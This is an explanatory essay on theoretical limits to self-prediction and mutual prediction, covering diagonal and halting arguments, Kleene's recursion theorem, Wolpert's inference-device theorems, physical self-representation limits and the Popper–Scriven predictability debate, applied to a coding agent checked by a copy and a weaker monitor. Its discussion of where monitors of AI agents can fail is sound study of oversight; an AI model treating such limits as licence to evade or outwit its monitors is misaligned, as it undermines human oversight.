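# Limits on AI systems predicting or monitoring themselves and copies of themselves

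## The question and the diagonal argument behind it

Limits on self-prediction restrict what a system can work out in advance about its own behaviour or the behaviour of systems like it. The subject grew out of mathematical logic in the 1930s, and philosophers and physicists later applied it to debates about determinism and free will. It also matters for artificial intelligence, because developers can ask AI models to predict their own behaviour and can use one model to check another. The basic difficulty is that a system that predicts itself may act differently because of the prediction. The source and extent of this difficulty are disputed.

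Suppose a developer runs a coding agent, a language model that writes and submits changes to software. Before the agent writes its next change (a patch), the developer asks it whether the patch will be safe. Once the patch exists, a copy of the agent checks it. A copy is a second running instance of the same model, with the same weights but possibly different input. A smaller, cheaper model watches both. The agent acts as a predictor, a system that states what it or another system will do before it does it. The copy and the smaller model are monitors, which examine an agent's actions or reasoning and flag or block what looks wrong. Monitors need not predict anything. These tasks differ greatly in difficulty, so even if no system can fully predict itself, it doesn't follow that the whole arrangement is hopeless.

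### Four tasks

To predict exactly whether a patch will be faulty, the agent must answer yes or no before the patch exists, and must never be wrong. A developer might accept a probability instead. If the agent puts the chance of a fault at 3 per cent and the patch turns out to be faulty, the outcome doesn't contradict the prediction. The developer can tell that the estimate was bad only from a long run of patches.

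The copy is better placed because it judges a patch that the agent has already proposed. The agent can change the patch in response to the verdict only by writing another one, which the copy can also read. But judging a patch may still require the copy to predict what the program will do when run.

Lastly, the developer may want to certify a property of everything the agent will ever do, for instance that it will never submit an unsafe patch, whatever anyone asks of it. This guarantee covers an unlimited number of cases, so the developer can't establish it by inspecting patches one at a time.

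The argument below applies directly to exact prediction and, with a small change, to certification. It applies much less directly to probabilistic prediction and to judging completed acts.

### A program that does the opposite

A diagonal argument refutes any claim to a universal predictor by constructing a case that does the opposite of what the predictor outputs. The name goes back to Georg Cantor's proof that no list can contain every infinite sequence of 0s and 1s. Flipping the first digit of the first sequence, the second digit of the second, and so on down the diagonal gives a new sequence that differs from every sequence on the list.

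For the version about prediction, take programs that need no input and that print either "yes" or "no" if they ever finish. Somebody offers a program called *predict* and makes two claims for it. Given the source code of any program of this sort, *predict* always finishes; and if the program prints a word, *predict* returns that word. (About a program that runs for ever, *predict* may return whichever word it likes.) Now write this:

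```
program contrary:
    code = the source code of contrary
    if predict(code) = "yes" then print "no"
    otherwise print "yes"
```

Since *predict* always finishes, *contrary* does too. It prints "no" if *predict* returns "yes", and "yes" if *predict* returns "no". Either way *predict* is wrong about *contrary*, so no program can satisfy both claims. The argument applies to any program used as *predict*, whether it simulates the other program step by step or guesses from a billion examples. There will always be an input on which it returns the wrong word or never returns. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson calls this task the Consistent Guessing Problem in the blog post *Rosser's Theorem via Turing machines*. He asked students on a midterm to prove it unsolvable, and reports that at least half succeeded.

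The same construction proves the halting theorem, which textbooks credit to Alan Turing. Here the claimed predictor takes a program and returns "stops" or "never stops". The contrary program runs the predictor on its own code, loops forever if the answer is "stops", and stops at once if the answer is "never stops". Strachey (1965) wrote this as a three-line routine in a letter to *The Computer Journal* headed "An impossible program". Turing had told Strachey a proof on a train in 1953, but Strachey promptly forgot the details and was left with the uneasy feeling that it must be long or complicated.

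Predicting a program's output is strictly easier than deciding whether the program will halt, but no program can do even that in general, so the difficulty of prediction does not come only from the difficulty of the halting problem. *The consistent guessing problem is easier than the halting problem* (Jessica Taylor, 2024) proves that a program with access to a perfect guesser of outputs still could not, in general, decide which programs halt. Andrew Drucker had an earlier proof.

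Turing's own paper, *On Computable Numbers* (1936), differs from the textbook account of the halting problem. Hamkins and Nenu (2024), in *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?*, point out that the word "halt" does not occur in it. Stephen Kleene gave the familiar self-referential proof in 1952, and Martin Davis supplied the name "halting problem" in 1958. Turing's machines, abstract computers that read and write symbols on a tape, are meant to run forever, writing out the digits of a number. Turing asked whether a general test could distinguish the machines that keep producing digits without end, which he called circle-free, from those that eventually stop producing them. He knew that flipping the digits on the diagonal would quickly prove that no such test exists, but he worried that this proof would leave readers feeling that "there must be something wrong".

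Turing preferred a proof that assumes the test exists and uses it to build a machine H. H goes through the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on, treating each as the code of a machine and applying the test to it. When a number passes, H counts how many have passed so far, say r, runs that machine until it has produced r digits, and writes down the last one. Every stage finishes, so H is circle-free. When H reaches its own number, the test cannot reject it, because H is circle-free. But if the test accepts it, H must find its own r-th digit by running itself up to that digit, which leads back to the same instruction, so the digit never appears. Neither verdict is possible, so the test cannot exist. H is arguably a better model of the coding agent's problem than *contrary* is. An agent that tries to learn what it will do by simulating itself in full, including the part where it simulates itself, fails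 even if it is not designed to contradict predictions.

Turing then proved that no machine can determine, for an arbitrary machine, whether it will ever print a given symbol, say 0. If printing a 0 stands for submitting an unsafe patch, this is the task of certification. Hamkins and Nenu give a short modern proof. Suppose a test for printing exists. Let q be the program that takes a program p and applies the test to find out whether p would ever print a 0 when run on its own code. If the result is yes, q stops without printing, and if the result is no, q prints a 0. Run on its own code, q prints a 0 if and only if it does not, which is a contradiction, so no such test exists. They regard this printing problem as almost identical to the halting problem. Certifying that a machine will keep producing digits forever, which was the purpose of Turing's original test, is strictly harder than either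 problem.

Seth Lloyd's *A Turing test for free will* (2013) applies the argument to a decider trying to predict its own decision. It assumes that a computer could in principle simulate the process of deciding. Each decider is given a number d, and d(k) is its decision on problem k. A simple extension of Turing's proof shows that no computer can compute the function that returns d(k) for every d and k, or "fail" if the decider never reaches a decision. Many decisions remain predictable, but no general method can identify beforehand the ones that are not. Even if mistakes are allowed, any given method must fail some of the time, although better methods fail less often. A decider asked what it will decide must therefore sometimes answer wrongly or admit that it does not know. Lloyd argues that this explains why people feel free even if the world is deterministic. The result also holds for deciders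 that use random or quantum steps.

### How a program gets hold of its own code

A program can legitimately use its own source code, as the first instruction in *contrary* does. Kleene showed in 1938 that it can do so without referring to itself by name or being given its own description as input. Strachey's routine uses the first method, which its programming language allowed, and Aaronson's proof uses the second.

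The program has two parts, instructions and data, and the data is the text of the instructions. When the program runs, the instructions write out the data twice, first in quotation marks, as data, and then without them, as instructions. Together these make up the complete source code. The program stores a copy of only its instructions and rebuilds the rest from that copy, so it never has to contain a full copy of itself, which would be impossible. It can then do anything with its source code that it could do with any other text, such as print it, measure it or pass it to a predictor.

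Kleene's recursion theorem generalizes this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Recursive Functions* presents the theorem for numbered programs. For every computable rule f that turns each program number into a program number, there is a number n for which program n and program f(n) behave identically.

1. For each x, let b(x) be the number of the program that first runs program x on the input x and, if a number comes out, goes on to behave like the program with that number. Writing this program down requires no running of anything, so b(x) exists for every x.
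2. Applying b and then f is a computable procedure, so some program carries it out. Let k be its number, and let n = b(k).
3. By step 1, program n runs program k on k. By step 2, what comes out is f(b(k)), which is f(n). Program n then behaves like program f(n), as the theorem requires.

To obtain *contrary*, let f be the rule that turns x into the program "run *predict* on program x and print the opposite". The theorem supplies an n for which program n behaves exactly like the program f(n), so program n prints the opposite of what *predict* returns about it. The same method yields a program that prints its own number, and one that adds its own number to whatever input it receives. The logician Robert Soare, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, called the proof "a diagonal argument that fails". The attempt to change every program's behaviour by some mechanical rewriting fails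 because at least one program behaves the same afterwards.

Any programming language capable of ordinary computation therefore allows self-reference, so forbidding programs to refer to themselves does not protect a predictor from *contrary*. But the theorem proves only that such programs exist, not that the coding agent is one of them or that it can read its own weights.

### What the argument does not show

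Every predictor gets some program wrong, but no single program makes every predictor wrong. *Contrary* prints the same word each time it runs, so either a predictor that always returns "yes" or one that always returns "no" is right about it. An outsider could also find the answer by running *contrary* and waiting for it to print. This works because *contrary* has *predict*, not the outsider, built into it.

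Access to its own source code does not by itself make a program unpredictable either. Swapping the two words that *contrary* prints gives a program that prints whatever *predict* returns about it. This new program also reads its own code and consults the same predictor, yet *predict* cannot be wrong about it. The prediction fails for *contrary* because *contrary* uses it to do the opposite, and most programs don't use predictions of their own behaviour at all.

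How rare the hard cases are depends on which programs are counted. Hamkins and Miasnikov, in *The halting problem is decidable on a set of asymptotic probability one*, proved that a fast method settles the halting problem for a set of Turing machines whose share of all machines with n internal states tends to 100 per cent as n grows. But nearly every random machine in their model runs off the end of its tape, and people do not write or train random machines. Tools for checking real software are better evidence. Cook, Podelski and Rybalchenko, in *Proving Program Termination*, still require every answer to be correct but let the tool return "unknown", which makes useful tools for proving that programs terminate possible. The halting theorem allows such tools. An observer can eventually see that a program has stopped, or that it has returned to an exact earlier state and is looping. As Hamkins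 and Nenu note, the cases nobody can recognise in general are the programs that run for ever without repeating themselves.

The contradiction is real but arises only under particular conditions, and there are four views about which condition matters most. Wolpert (2017), in *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge*, traces the limit to the predictor's being part of the universe it predicts. He proves, for an abstract model called an inference device, that limits remain even without self-reference and with more computing power than any Turing machine has. A second view is that the problem comes from revealing the prediction. Dorst, in *Laws, Melodies, and the Paradox of Predictability*, describes a counterpredictive device that lights a green lamp if the input is "red" and a red lamp if the input is "green". It can falsify a prediction only if someone feeds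 that prediction into it. A third view emphasizes size and computing time, since *contrary* has to contain *predict* and run for at least as long. A predictor with more room and more time than its subject might therefore avoid the contradiction. The fourth view is that the problem comes from requiring certainty, and that a system allowed to answer in probabilities can predict itself.

The views differ on three practical questions. The first is whether a model can predict its own behaviour better than an outsider who has seen the same record of it. The second is whether a copy can monitor a model, or whether being the same model makes it a worse judge. The third is whether a weaker monitor can oversee a stronger agent whose next move it cannot predict. This last question brings in Rice's theorem, which extends the halting theorem to every non-trivial property of what programs compute.

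## The view that no predictor inside the world can be right about everything

The program *contrary* defeats a predictor by running it as a subroutine and reversing its output. Wolpert's theory does not rely on programs, so it covers any system that predicts, observes, remembers or controls, however it works. Its only assumption is that the system is part of the world it answers questions about. The system's answers are then events in that world, so some questions about the world are questions about those answers. The physicist Donald MacKay and the philosopher Karl Popper had argued informally for similar limits on prediction. Wolpert first presented the mathematics at length in *Physical limits of inference* (2007), and the 2017 paper simplifies and extends it.

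### Inference devices

The theory starts from a set U of possible histories of the universe. Each history u in U is complete and obeys the laws of physics. Every physical fact is a function of u. For instance, the state of the sky over Greenwich at noon is a function that assigns "cloudy" to some histories and "clear" to the others. Let Γ (gamma) be the quantity someone wants to know, and assume that it takes at least two values.

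Someone who predicts Γ first considers a question and later gives an answer. Both are physical events, so both are functions of u. The setup X(u) is the predictor's whole preparation in history u, including the question, the program it runs and the data it holds. The conclusion Y(u) is its answer, either "yes" (written 1) or "no" (written −1). An inference device is the pair of functions (X, Y), and the only condition is that each answer occurs in at least one history in U. The definition doesn't depend on time, so it covers prediction, where the answer comes before the event, as well as observation and memory, where it comes afterwards.

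A device weakly infers Γ if, for every value γ that Γ can take, the device has some setup x such that, in every history u where X(u) = x, the answer Y(u) is "yes" exactly when Γ(u) = γ. Wolpert describes this as a worst-case definition, in which a malicious demon chooses which value to ask about and the scientist must then be able to choose a setup that guarantees a correct answer. A universe with only three histories is enough to illustrate the definition.

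| History u | Setup X(u) | Answer Y(u) | Quantity Γ(u) |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | yes | 1 |
| b | 2 | no | 1 |
| c | 1 | no | 2 |

For the question "Is Γ equal to 1?", the right choice is setup 1, which leaves histories a and c open. In a the device correctly answers "yes", since Γ is 1, and in c it correctly answers "no", since Γ is 2. For the question "Is Γ equal to 2?", setup 1 would fail, because in a the device would answer "yes" while Γ is 1. Setup 2 works because it leaves only b open, where the device answers "no" and Γ is not 2. The device therefore weakly infers Γ. Weak inference includes both something like observation and something closer to control. Setup 1 resembles observation, because the preparation doesn't fix the answer. Setup 2 is closer to control, because it settles both the answer and Γ in advance.

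### The first demon theorem

Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intellect that knew every force and position in nature and could see the future as plainly as the past. Wolpert names two theorems after this intellect, known as Laplace's demon. The first is that every device fails to infer at least one quantity.

The proof takes Γ to be the device's own answer Y. To infer Y, the device needs a setup that guarantees a correct answer to the question "Is your answer 'no'?" But in any history with that setup, if the device answers "yes", the correct answer is "no", and if it answers "no", the correct answer is "yes". No setup can therefore guarantee a correct answer, so the device cannot infer Y.

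The same question can be asked about the physical state of the world at a later time, so it is not just a verbal trick. Suppose that the universe is deterministic, and that Laplace hears a question in the morning and settles on an answer by eleven o'clock. The laws of physics carry all the states of the universe at eleven in which he is thinking "yes" forward to a definite set of states at noon. If the question is whether the universe at noon will lie outside that set, he is bound to be wrong, because it will lie outside exactly when he does not answer "yes". Neither extra computing time nor a program that already contained the correct answer would help him, because what counts is the conclusion he finally draws.

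Laplace might respond by building a second demon for the quantity the first gets wrong, then a third, and so on, with an overseer demon to pick the right one for each question. The theory allows a second device to infer what the first cannot. But the demons and their overseer together have a setup, namely the way the whole collection starts out, and they give one final answer, so they form a single device (X, Y). The theorem applies to that device too, so there is still a quantity it cannot infer, though a different one from the first demon's.

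The blind spot can be very small, however. Suppose a developer asks the coding agent about its next patch, and the agent then does whatever it said it would do. The agent is right whether it answers "yes" or "no" to "Will you change the test files?", and the same is true of "Will you leave the test files alone?" It therefore weakly infers its own next act. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the act depends on the question and the answer together, and the only thing the agent fails to infer is the bare "yes" or "no". So the theorem doesn't imply that a system can't predict its own behaviour. Wolpert accepts that the limit is often irrelevant in practice, since people usually want to know a particular set of quantities, not all of them. If each quantity in the set still varies within some part of U smaller than the whole, a single device can infer them all.

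### Two devices that predict each other

The second theorem is that no two distinguishable devices can weakly infer each other's answers. It is more informative than the first because it concerns devices that somebody might actually build. Two devices are distinguishable if every setup of one can occur together with every setup of the other. Two copies of one model could meet this condition if someone could prompt each independently of the other.

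We can call the devices Alice and Bob. If Bob can infer Alice's answer, he has a setup that guarantees a correct reply to "Is Alice's answer 'yes'?" If Alice can infer Bob's, she has a setup that guarantees a correct reply to "Is Bob's answer 'no'?" Because the devices are distinguishable, some history contains both setups, with four possible pairs of answers.

| Alice's answer | Bob's answer | Who is wrong |
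|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | Alice, since Bob's answer is not "no" |
| yes | no | Bob, since Alice's answer is "yes" |
| no | yes | Bob, since Alice's answer is not "yes" |
| no | no | Alice, since Bob's answer is "no" |

One of them is wrong in every row, so at least one of the supposed guarantees is false.

Wolpert illustrates the same argument with a grid. Each cell is one possible history and holds a purple particle and a yellow particle, each with its spin up or down. The purple device's setup is the row, and its answer is the purple spin. The yellow device's setup is the column, and its answer is the yellow spin. The purple device can infer the yellow one only if the two spins agree in every cell of one row and differ in every cell of another. The yellow device can infer the purple one only if there are two such columns. The devices can't both infer each other, because the row of agreement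 would cross the column of difference, and the spins in that cell would have to both agree and differ.

The theorem fails without distinguishability. For example, a single switch could set up both devices, making their answers always agree in one position and always differ in the other. Each device can then infer the other, because the switch can't be in both positions at once and the pair of questions that would lead to a contradiction never arises. Three devices can even infer one another in a circle while every pair is distinguishable. Each device could have two settings, "match" and "differ", which make its answer equal or opposite to that of the next device. The answers contradict one another only if the number of "differ" settings is odd, and a universe may contain no history in which it is. Any two devices can still have any combination of settings, as long as the third makes the number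 even. The circle is impossible if every combination of the three setups is possible.

It follows that in any group of distinguishable devices, at most one can infer all the rest. If one does, each of the others fails on at least three different yes-or-no quantities, unless its answers match the first device's in every history or are the opposite in every history. The result rules out two systems perfectly predicting each other, but not one system perfectly predicting another.

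### Emulating a whole device

Weak inference of a device concerns the answer it actually gives. Strong inference is the ability to work out what the device would answer under any setup, much as a universal Turing machine can run any other machine on any input. Alice strongly infers Bob if, for each of his setups and each of the two questions about his answer, one of her own setups forces Bob into that setup and guarantees that her reply is correct. A tester who chooses a model's prompts and then predicts its replies has this kind of control over the model, if the choice of prompt counts as part of the tester's own setup.

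If Alice strongly infers Bob, she can weakly infer everything he can. But Wolpert proves that no two devices can strongly infer each other, whether or not they are distinguishable. Suppose Alice and Bob could. Pick any setup s of Alice's. Bob has some setup t that forces Alice into s. Alice must have two setups that force Bob into t, one for asking whether his answer is "yes" and one for asking whether it is "no". These setups must differ, because under one her answer always equals his and under the other it never does. Yet t forces Alice into s, so both would have to be s, which is a contradiction.

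A universe can therefore contain at most one device that strongly infers all the others. Wolpert half-jokingly calls this part of a "monotheism theorem". Emulation is still possible in one direction. If every setup of a device leaves more than two histories open, the mathematics allows another device that strongly infers it.

*Physical limits of inference* also has a result about checking answers, which is closer to what a monitor does. Wolpert adds to a device a third function that records which question it is addressing. A second device corrects the first if, under at least one setup, its "yes" or "no" always accurately reports whether the first has answered its question correctly. For every device, there is some device it cannot correct. This rules out a universal checker, but like the first demon theorem it only establishes that a bad case exists, so it gives no reason to think that a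 given monitor will fail on a given agent.

### Dropping the guarantee

All these results concern answers that are certain to be right. To see how much still holds without certainty, Wolpert assigns a probability to each history and measures how accurate a device is. For each question about Γ, he takes the setup that gives the device its best result and subtracts the probability that its answer is wrong from the probability that it is right. The accuracy is the average of these differences over all the questions. An accuracy of 1 means the device is always right, and 0 means it does no better than a coin toss. An accuracy of 1/2 means it is right three times in four on average, since 3/4 − 1/4 = 1/2.

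On this scale, the second demon theorem sets almost no limit. Proposition 10 of the 2017 paper describes two distinguishable devices that are both almost always right about each other. The example has sixteen histories, whose probabilities depend on two numbers, a and b, with 2a + 6b = 1. Under setup 1, each device's question is whether the other's answer is "yes", and under setup −1, it is whether the other's answer is "no". A device is therefore right under setup 1 when the two answers agree, and under setup −1 when they differ. With b = 0.01 and a = 0.47, the sixteen histories reduce to four cases.

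| Alice's setup | Bob's setup | Their answers | Probability | Who is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | agree | 0.94 | nobody |
| 1 | −1 | differ | 0.02 | Alice |
| −1 | 1 | differ | 0.02 | Bob |
| −1 | −1 | differ | 0.02 | nobody |

Under setup 1, Alice is right with probability 0.94/0.96, or about 98 per cent. Under setup −1 she is always right. Her overall accuracy is a/(a + b) = 0.47/0.48, or about 0.98, and Bob's is the same. Making b smaller brings both arbitrarily close to 1. The devices are still distinguishable, since every combination of setups can occur, and one of them must still be wrong in the two middle rows, but those rows are rare. On a stricter scale that Wolpert mentions, which counts only the harder of the two questions, the figure is still 0.46/0.48, or about 0.96, so the choice of scale does not explain the high accuracy.

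The example depends on a strong correlation between the setups, in which one device is nearly always set up for the first question when the other is. Proposition 11 covers the case without this correlation. If each device has two equally likely setups, and the two devices' setups are statistically independent, the product of their accuracies cannot exceed 1/4. Both devices can reach 1/2, for example, by answering one question perfectly and guessing at the other.

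This follows from the four cases. When the setups are independent and evenly distributed, Alice and Bob ask opposite kinds of question half the time, and whenever they do, one of them is wrong. Their error rates therefore add up to at least one half, so their accuracies cannot add up to more than 1. If Alice were always right about Bob, Bob could only guess about Alice. Wolpert notes that a bound on a product resembles Heisenberg's uncertainty principle in quantum mechanics, but says the theory has no measure of distance or time with which to state a real counterpart.

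So a substantial limit remains even without certainty, but it comes from the independence of the two setups. Being inside the same universe is not enough to produce it, since the devices in Proposition 10 are too. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) goes further, describing agents that are part of their world yet form consistent probabilistic predictions of themselves and one another.

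When probabilities are taken into account, one device can also emulate another without matching its accuracy. Wolpert constructs a case in which one device is almost always right about some quantity, and a second device strongly infers the first but does no better than chance on that quantity. The second device can emulate the first only under rare setups, and the first performs badly under those setups. So a monitor that can reproduce an agent's answers on selected tests may be less reliable than the agent is in ordinary use.

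### Whether weak inference is too weak

One objection to the theory is that weak inference demands too little to count as knowledge. Suppose a camera only stores pictures of a person, and let Γ be that person's sleepiness on a scale from 0 to 255. Let X be the brightness of the top-left pixel, with a brightness of 90 read as the question "Is the sleepiness level 90?" Suppose also that a separate program could estimate sleepiness from the picture without error. Let Y be "yes" when that program's estimate would equal the pixel's brightness, and "no" otherwise. The pair (X, Y) satisfies the definition, so the camera weakly infers sleepiness even though it has no model of sleepiness. The ability to estimate sleepiness comes entirely from the function Y, which whoever applies the theory is free to choose.

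The theory's proofs include a more extreme case, a device that has a different setup for every history and answers "no" in all but one. For almost any question, the device has a setup that makes it right, because that setup occurs only in a history where "no" is true. The device therefore weakly infers every quantity with three or more values, although nobody would say that it knows anything.

This laxity strengthens the impossibility theorems, because a device that cannot meet a lax condition cannot meet a stricter one that includes it. Wolpert defines one such stricter condition, called physical knowledge. To know that Γ has the value γ, a device must weakly infer Γ, and within the relevant set of histories it must also answer "yes" when the question is about γ and "no" when it is about any other value. Both demon theorems also hold for physical knowledge. There is always some quantity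 that a device never knows, and of two distinguishable devices, at least one never knows the other's answer.

However, the defence works only in that direction. A proof that a device weakly infers a quantity is poor evidence that the device knows it, so the theory is of little use for finding out what a trained model has learned. The defence also doesn't cover conditions that omit part of weak inference. For example, a forecaster who gives probabilities doesn't try to guarantee an answer, so the impossibility of a guarantee is no objection to the forecasts.

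### Limits from physics

The demon theorems hold under any laws of nature, so they don't determine how much an observer can learn through physical interaction. *The View from Within* (Gonda, Fankhauser and De les Coves, 2026) studies this in a toy world of classical particles that move deterministically. An observer in this world is a collection of particles, and its record is part of its own state, such as the positions of its particles. It learns about an object by interacting with it, so that its record becomes correlated with the object's state. What it can learn depends on how much of its own state counts as its record and how precisely it knows the starting state of its measuring equipment.

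Many of these observers face limits even though nothing in their world is random. An observer whose record is its complete physical state, but who starts with only partial information about its equipment, can learn at most half of the object's variables. Gonda and colleagues also found tighter limits on predicting an object's later state than on working out its earlier one. The demon theorems apply equally to prediction and memory, so this asymmetry is new. It also concerns knowledge of other things, not just of the observer's own answers. But it comes from the interactions that this toy physics permits, and might differ under other laws.

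In *Principled Limitations on Self-Representation for Generic Physical Systems*, Fields, Glazebrook and Levin (2024) make a broader claim that directly concerns self-knowledge. They asked whether a system can represent itself completely if it gains an extra component that observes the rest. Their model divides the world into a system and its environment, or a system into two components, with a boundary between them that passes only a limited number of bits. To interpret those bits, a component needs a reference frame, which is a physical standard like a metre stick. They prove that no component can use its reference frames to determine the size or the full input-output behaviour of any reference frame, its own or another component's.

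The first part of the proof is a counting argument. A reference frame that reads m bits needs more than m binary parts, so it cannot inspect all of its own parts. A component also cannot fully measure frames elsewhere, because the boundary hides some of what it would have to measure. A component that monitors the rest of the system is therefore in the same position as an outside observer, and a second component that monitors the first is no better placed. Fields and colleagues conclude that adding layers can never complete a self-model. This is a physical argument similar to the overseer demon, but the obstacle is a lack of access rather than a contradiction.

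Under the theorem, a system can have a self-model and use it to influence its own parts, but it cannot build or confirm that model by self-observation alone. However, the counting argument limits what a component can learn by measuring itself, not what it can store, and a program can rebuild its complete source code from a small stock of data. Fields and colleagues add that even a system with a full copy of its program could not, in general, work out its own input-output behaviour. This is true, but here they rely on Rice's theorem, a result about computation, and not on their physical model. They note that, for non-quantum systems, their result also follows from an older theorem by Edward Moore. Under that theorem, no finite series of tests can establish for certain what a black box computes, though tests can still support a very good guess.

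Fields and colleagues claim too much when they apply their argument to neural networks. During training, a separate switch determines whether a network is processing inputs or updating its weights. They argue that the network cannot represent which of the two is happening, and that sending it a signal from the switch would make no difference because the signal would be constant within each mode. But the signal would still differ between modes, so a network that received it could respond differently in each. Their more modest conclusion is better supported: a network's explanations of its own behaviour come from a part that lacks full access to the rest, so nobody should assume they are accurate.

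*Constructive realization of self-referential prediction limits in quantum control* (Wani, Perales-Eceiza and colleagues, 2026) is the most recent attempt to realize the abstract limit in hardware. The paper covers laboratory experiments under computer control. A predictor receives a complete description of an experiment and must state, before a deadline, which of two results the experiment will record. In the proposed optical version, a single photon enters an interferometer and reaches one of two detectors. The controller runs the predictor on the description of that same experiment, then adjusts the phase of the light so that the photon reaches the detector the predictor did not name. Any deterministic predictor with a fixed time limit is wrong about an experiment that uses its forecast in this way.

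The experiment adds a deadline and a photon to *contrary*. The proof uses Kleene's recursion theorem to give the experiment its own description. Wani and colleagues say that the obstacle is computational, not quantum, and that classical reversible computing would in principle suffice. The experiment is not a new test of the demon theorems, because it needs a computable predictor and a controller that reads the forecast, and those theorems require neither. The paper does add an estimate of the computing resources needed, which grow only polynomially for efficient predictors. It also states the engineering condition clearly: the contradiction requires a path, within a single run, from the experiment's description through the predictor to something that can change the result.

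Wani and colleagues call a design "Gödel-safe" if it blocks that path. Engineers may still log the description, audit it or use it to configure later runs. Blocking the path removes this counterexample but doesn't make any predictor accurate. In this experiment at least, the problem seems to come more from the controller being able to read the forecast in time to act on it than from the predictor being inside the laboratory.

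## The view that prediction fails when the predicted system learns the prediction

Philosophers were discussing machines that receive a prediction of their behaviour and act against it long before anyone proposed building one with a photon. They call the puzzle these machines raise the paradox of predictability. Dorst states it with the counterpredictive device mentioned earlier, a box that receives a prediction of which lamp it will light, red or green, and lights the other one. Suppose the laws of nature are deterministic, so that the laws and the state of the world at one time together settle everything that happens later. Suppose also that a predictor in that world knows the laws and one complete past state, and can calculate without limit. The predictor should get the colour right, but if someone enters its prediction into the box, the box should light the other lamp.

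Three conditions cannot all hold: the predictor makes a correct prediction, the device receives it, and the device works. Any two can hold without the third. If the predictor seals its prediction in an envelope and the device receives someone else's guess, the prediction can be correct and the device can work. If the device has a loose wire, it can receive the correct prediction "red" and light the red lamp. If the device works and receives the prediction, the prediction is wrong. Dorst accepts that this is not strictly a paradox, since the three conditions never hold together and no contradiction occurs. But the predictor seems to lack nothing, so its failure at such a simple task still needs an explanation.

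The device can be any circuit that turns each of two signals into the other, and a deterministic world can easily contain one. It doesn't need free will or any understanding of what a prediction is.

### What Popper, MacKay and Scriven claimed

Popper gave the first version of the argument in *Indeterminism in Quantum Physics and in Classical Physics* (1950). He wanted to show that even classical physics does not make every event predictable from within the world, because no physical predictor can predict all its own future states. In *One Approach to the Necessary Conditions of Free Will*, Takács describes a physical and a logical obstacle that Popper saw. The physical obstacle is that once the predicted system has information about its predictor, its behaviour depends on what the predictor does, so the predictor has to predict itself as well. The logical obstacle rests on Gödel's first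 incompleteness theorem, by which any consistent formal system with enough arithmetic leaves some statements neither provable nor refutable. The physical obstacle is more persuasive, because forecasting which lamp will light does not require settling an undecidable statement of arithmetic.

In *On the Logical Indeterminacy of a Free Choice* (1960), MacKay considered what happens when people learn a prediction of their own choices. A person's beliefs are part of their brain's state, so an account of the brain that is complete and accurate before the person reads it will go out of date if they read and believe it. MacKay concluded that people cannot accept an observer's prediction of their choices as already settled, and he denied that there is a single true account for both the observer and the chooser.

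In a footnote, Wolpert objects to MacKay's claim that a prediction about a person cannot account for how learning it will affect them. Engineers account for such effects in adaptive control, where a controller revises its model of a system while acting on it. Bellman's equations do too, because they define the best action now in terms of the best actions later, so the plan already covers how the controller will respond to what it has learned by then. Wolpert also finds that parts of Popper's argument, including the notion of "structurally identical predictors", have no formal meaning.

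The objection shows that MacKay's claim does not hold in general. A forecaster who knows how drivers react to traffic forecasts can sometimes pick a forecast that stays true after they hear it. But with the lamps, even a forecaster who knows exactly how the device reacts cannot give it a correct forecast, because "red" leads to green, "green" leads to red, and there is no third option.

Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, claimed more than either of them. Predictors can usually protect a prediction by keeping it secret, but Scriven argued that in some cases they cannot make a true one at all: "Secret predictions are still predictions; unmakable ones are not." His theorem concerns a predictor and an avoider, a person who wants to prove the predictor wrong. It makes three assumptions about the avoider:

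1. The avoider chooses rationally among two or more options and is able to take any of them.
2. Surprising the predictor matters more to the avoider than any difference between the options. If the best option is worth 10 and the worst 7, a surprise must be worth more than 3.
3. The avoider knows exactly what information the predictor has, and has time to work out everything that follows from it before choosing.

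Suppose the predictor's information correctly implies that the avoider will take a certain option. The predictor, being rational, predicts that option. The avoider repeats the reasoning, reaches the same prediction and takes a different option, so the prediction is false, contrary to the assumption. Scriven concludes that the information implies either a false prediction or no prediction at all.

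A third person watching the predictor and the avoider might still foresee the outcome, but only if the avoider doesn't know what that person knows, or doesn't mind proving them right. With n options, an avoider can contradict at most n − 1 predictors at once. Scriven adds that an avoider can also defeat predictions about frequencies. If the predictor concludes that the avoider will choose from the first half of the options 30 per cent of the time, the avoider can do so 70 per cent of the time instead, though this requires a series of choices.

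Scriven concluded that it is a mistake to equate determinism with predictability, not that determinism is false. He thought that the avoider's choice could still be explained exactly afterwards.

### Whether both can finish their calculations

Scriven's avoider has to calculate the prediction before acting. Lewis and Richardson argue in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability* (1966) that the proof fails because of this requirement. A failed prediction shows that the avoider is unpredictable in principle only if the predictor had everything it needed, including enough computing time. Otherwise it shows only that this predictor was not good enough. The avoider needs enough time too, because it can't deliberately contradict a prediction it hasn't finished calculating.

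The predictor has to allow for whatever the avoider will calculate, and the avoider has to repeat whatever the predictor calculated, so how much calculation each needs depends on how much the other does. Suppose each needs at least one step more than the other takes. If the avoider takes 1,000 steps, the predictor needs 1,001, but then the avoider needs 1,002, and so on, so no pair of numbers is enough for both. Scriven tacitly assumed that some pair would be enough, which Lewis and Richardson call the Compatibility Premise. They find no reason to believe it, and they count the strange conclusion it leads to as a reason to reject it.

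Without the premise, two ordinary outcomes are possible. If the predictor finishes and the avoider doesn't, the avoider has no chance to learn the prediction, and the prediction comes true. If the predictor doesn't finish, it can only guess. Neither outcome shows that anything is unpredictable in principle.

The premise is easy to overlook because the sentence "both can in principle finish" is ambiguous. It may mean that against any avoider some predictor could finish, and that against any predictor some avoider could finish. Lewis and Richardson accept both claims. Or it may mean that one predictor and one avoider could both finish against each other, which is the Compatibility Premise. So for every predictor there may be an avoider it cannot predict, but it doesn't follow that a single avoider defeats every predictor. The same is true of predictors and programs like *contrary*.

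Scriven might instead suppose an avoider with no limits, who puts off choosing until the calculation is done. But the predictor could then be unlimited too. If either ever finished calculating, the other could eventually finish as well, and the Compatibility Premise would be true. So the premise is false only if neither ever stops calculating, and Lewis and Richardson do not grant that endless calculation is possible even in principle.

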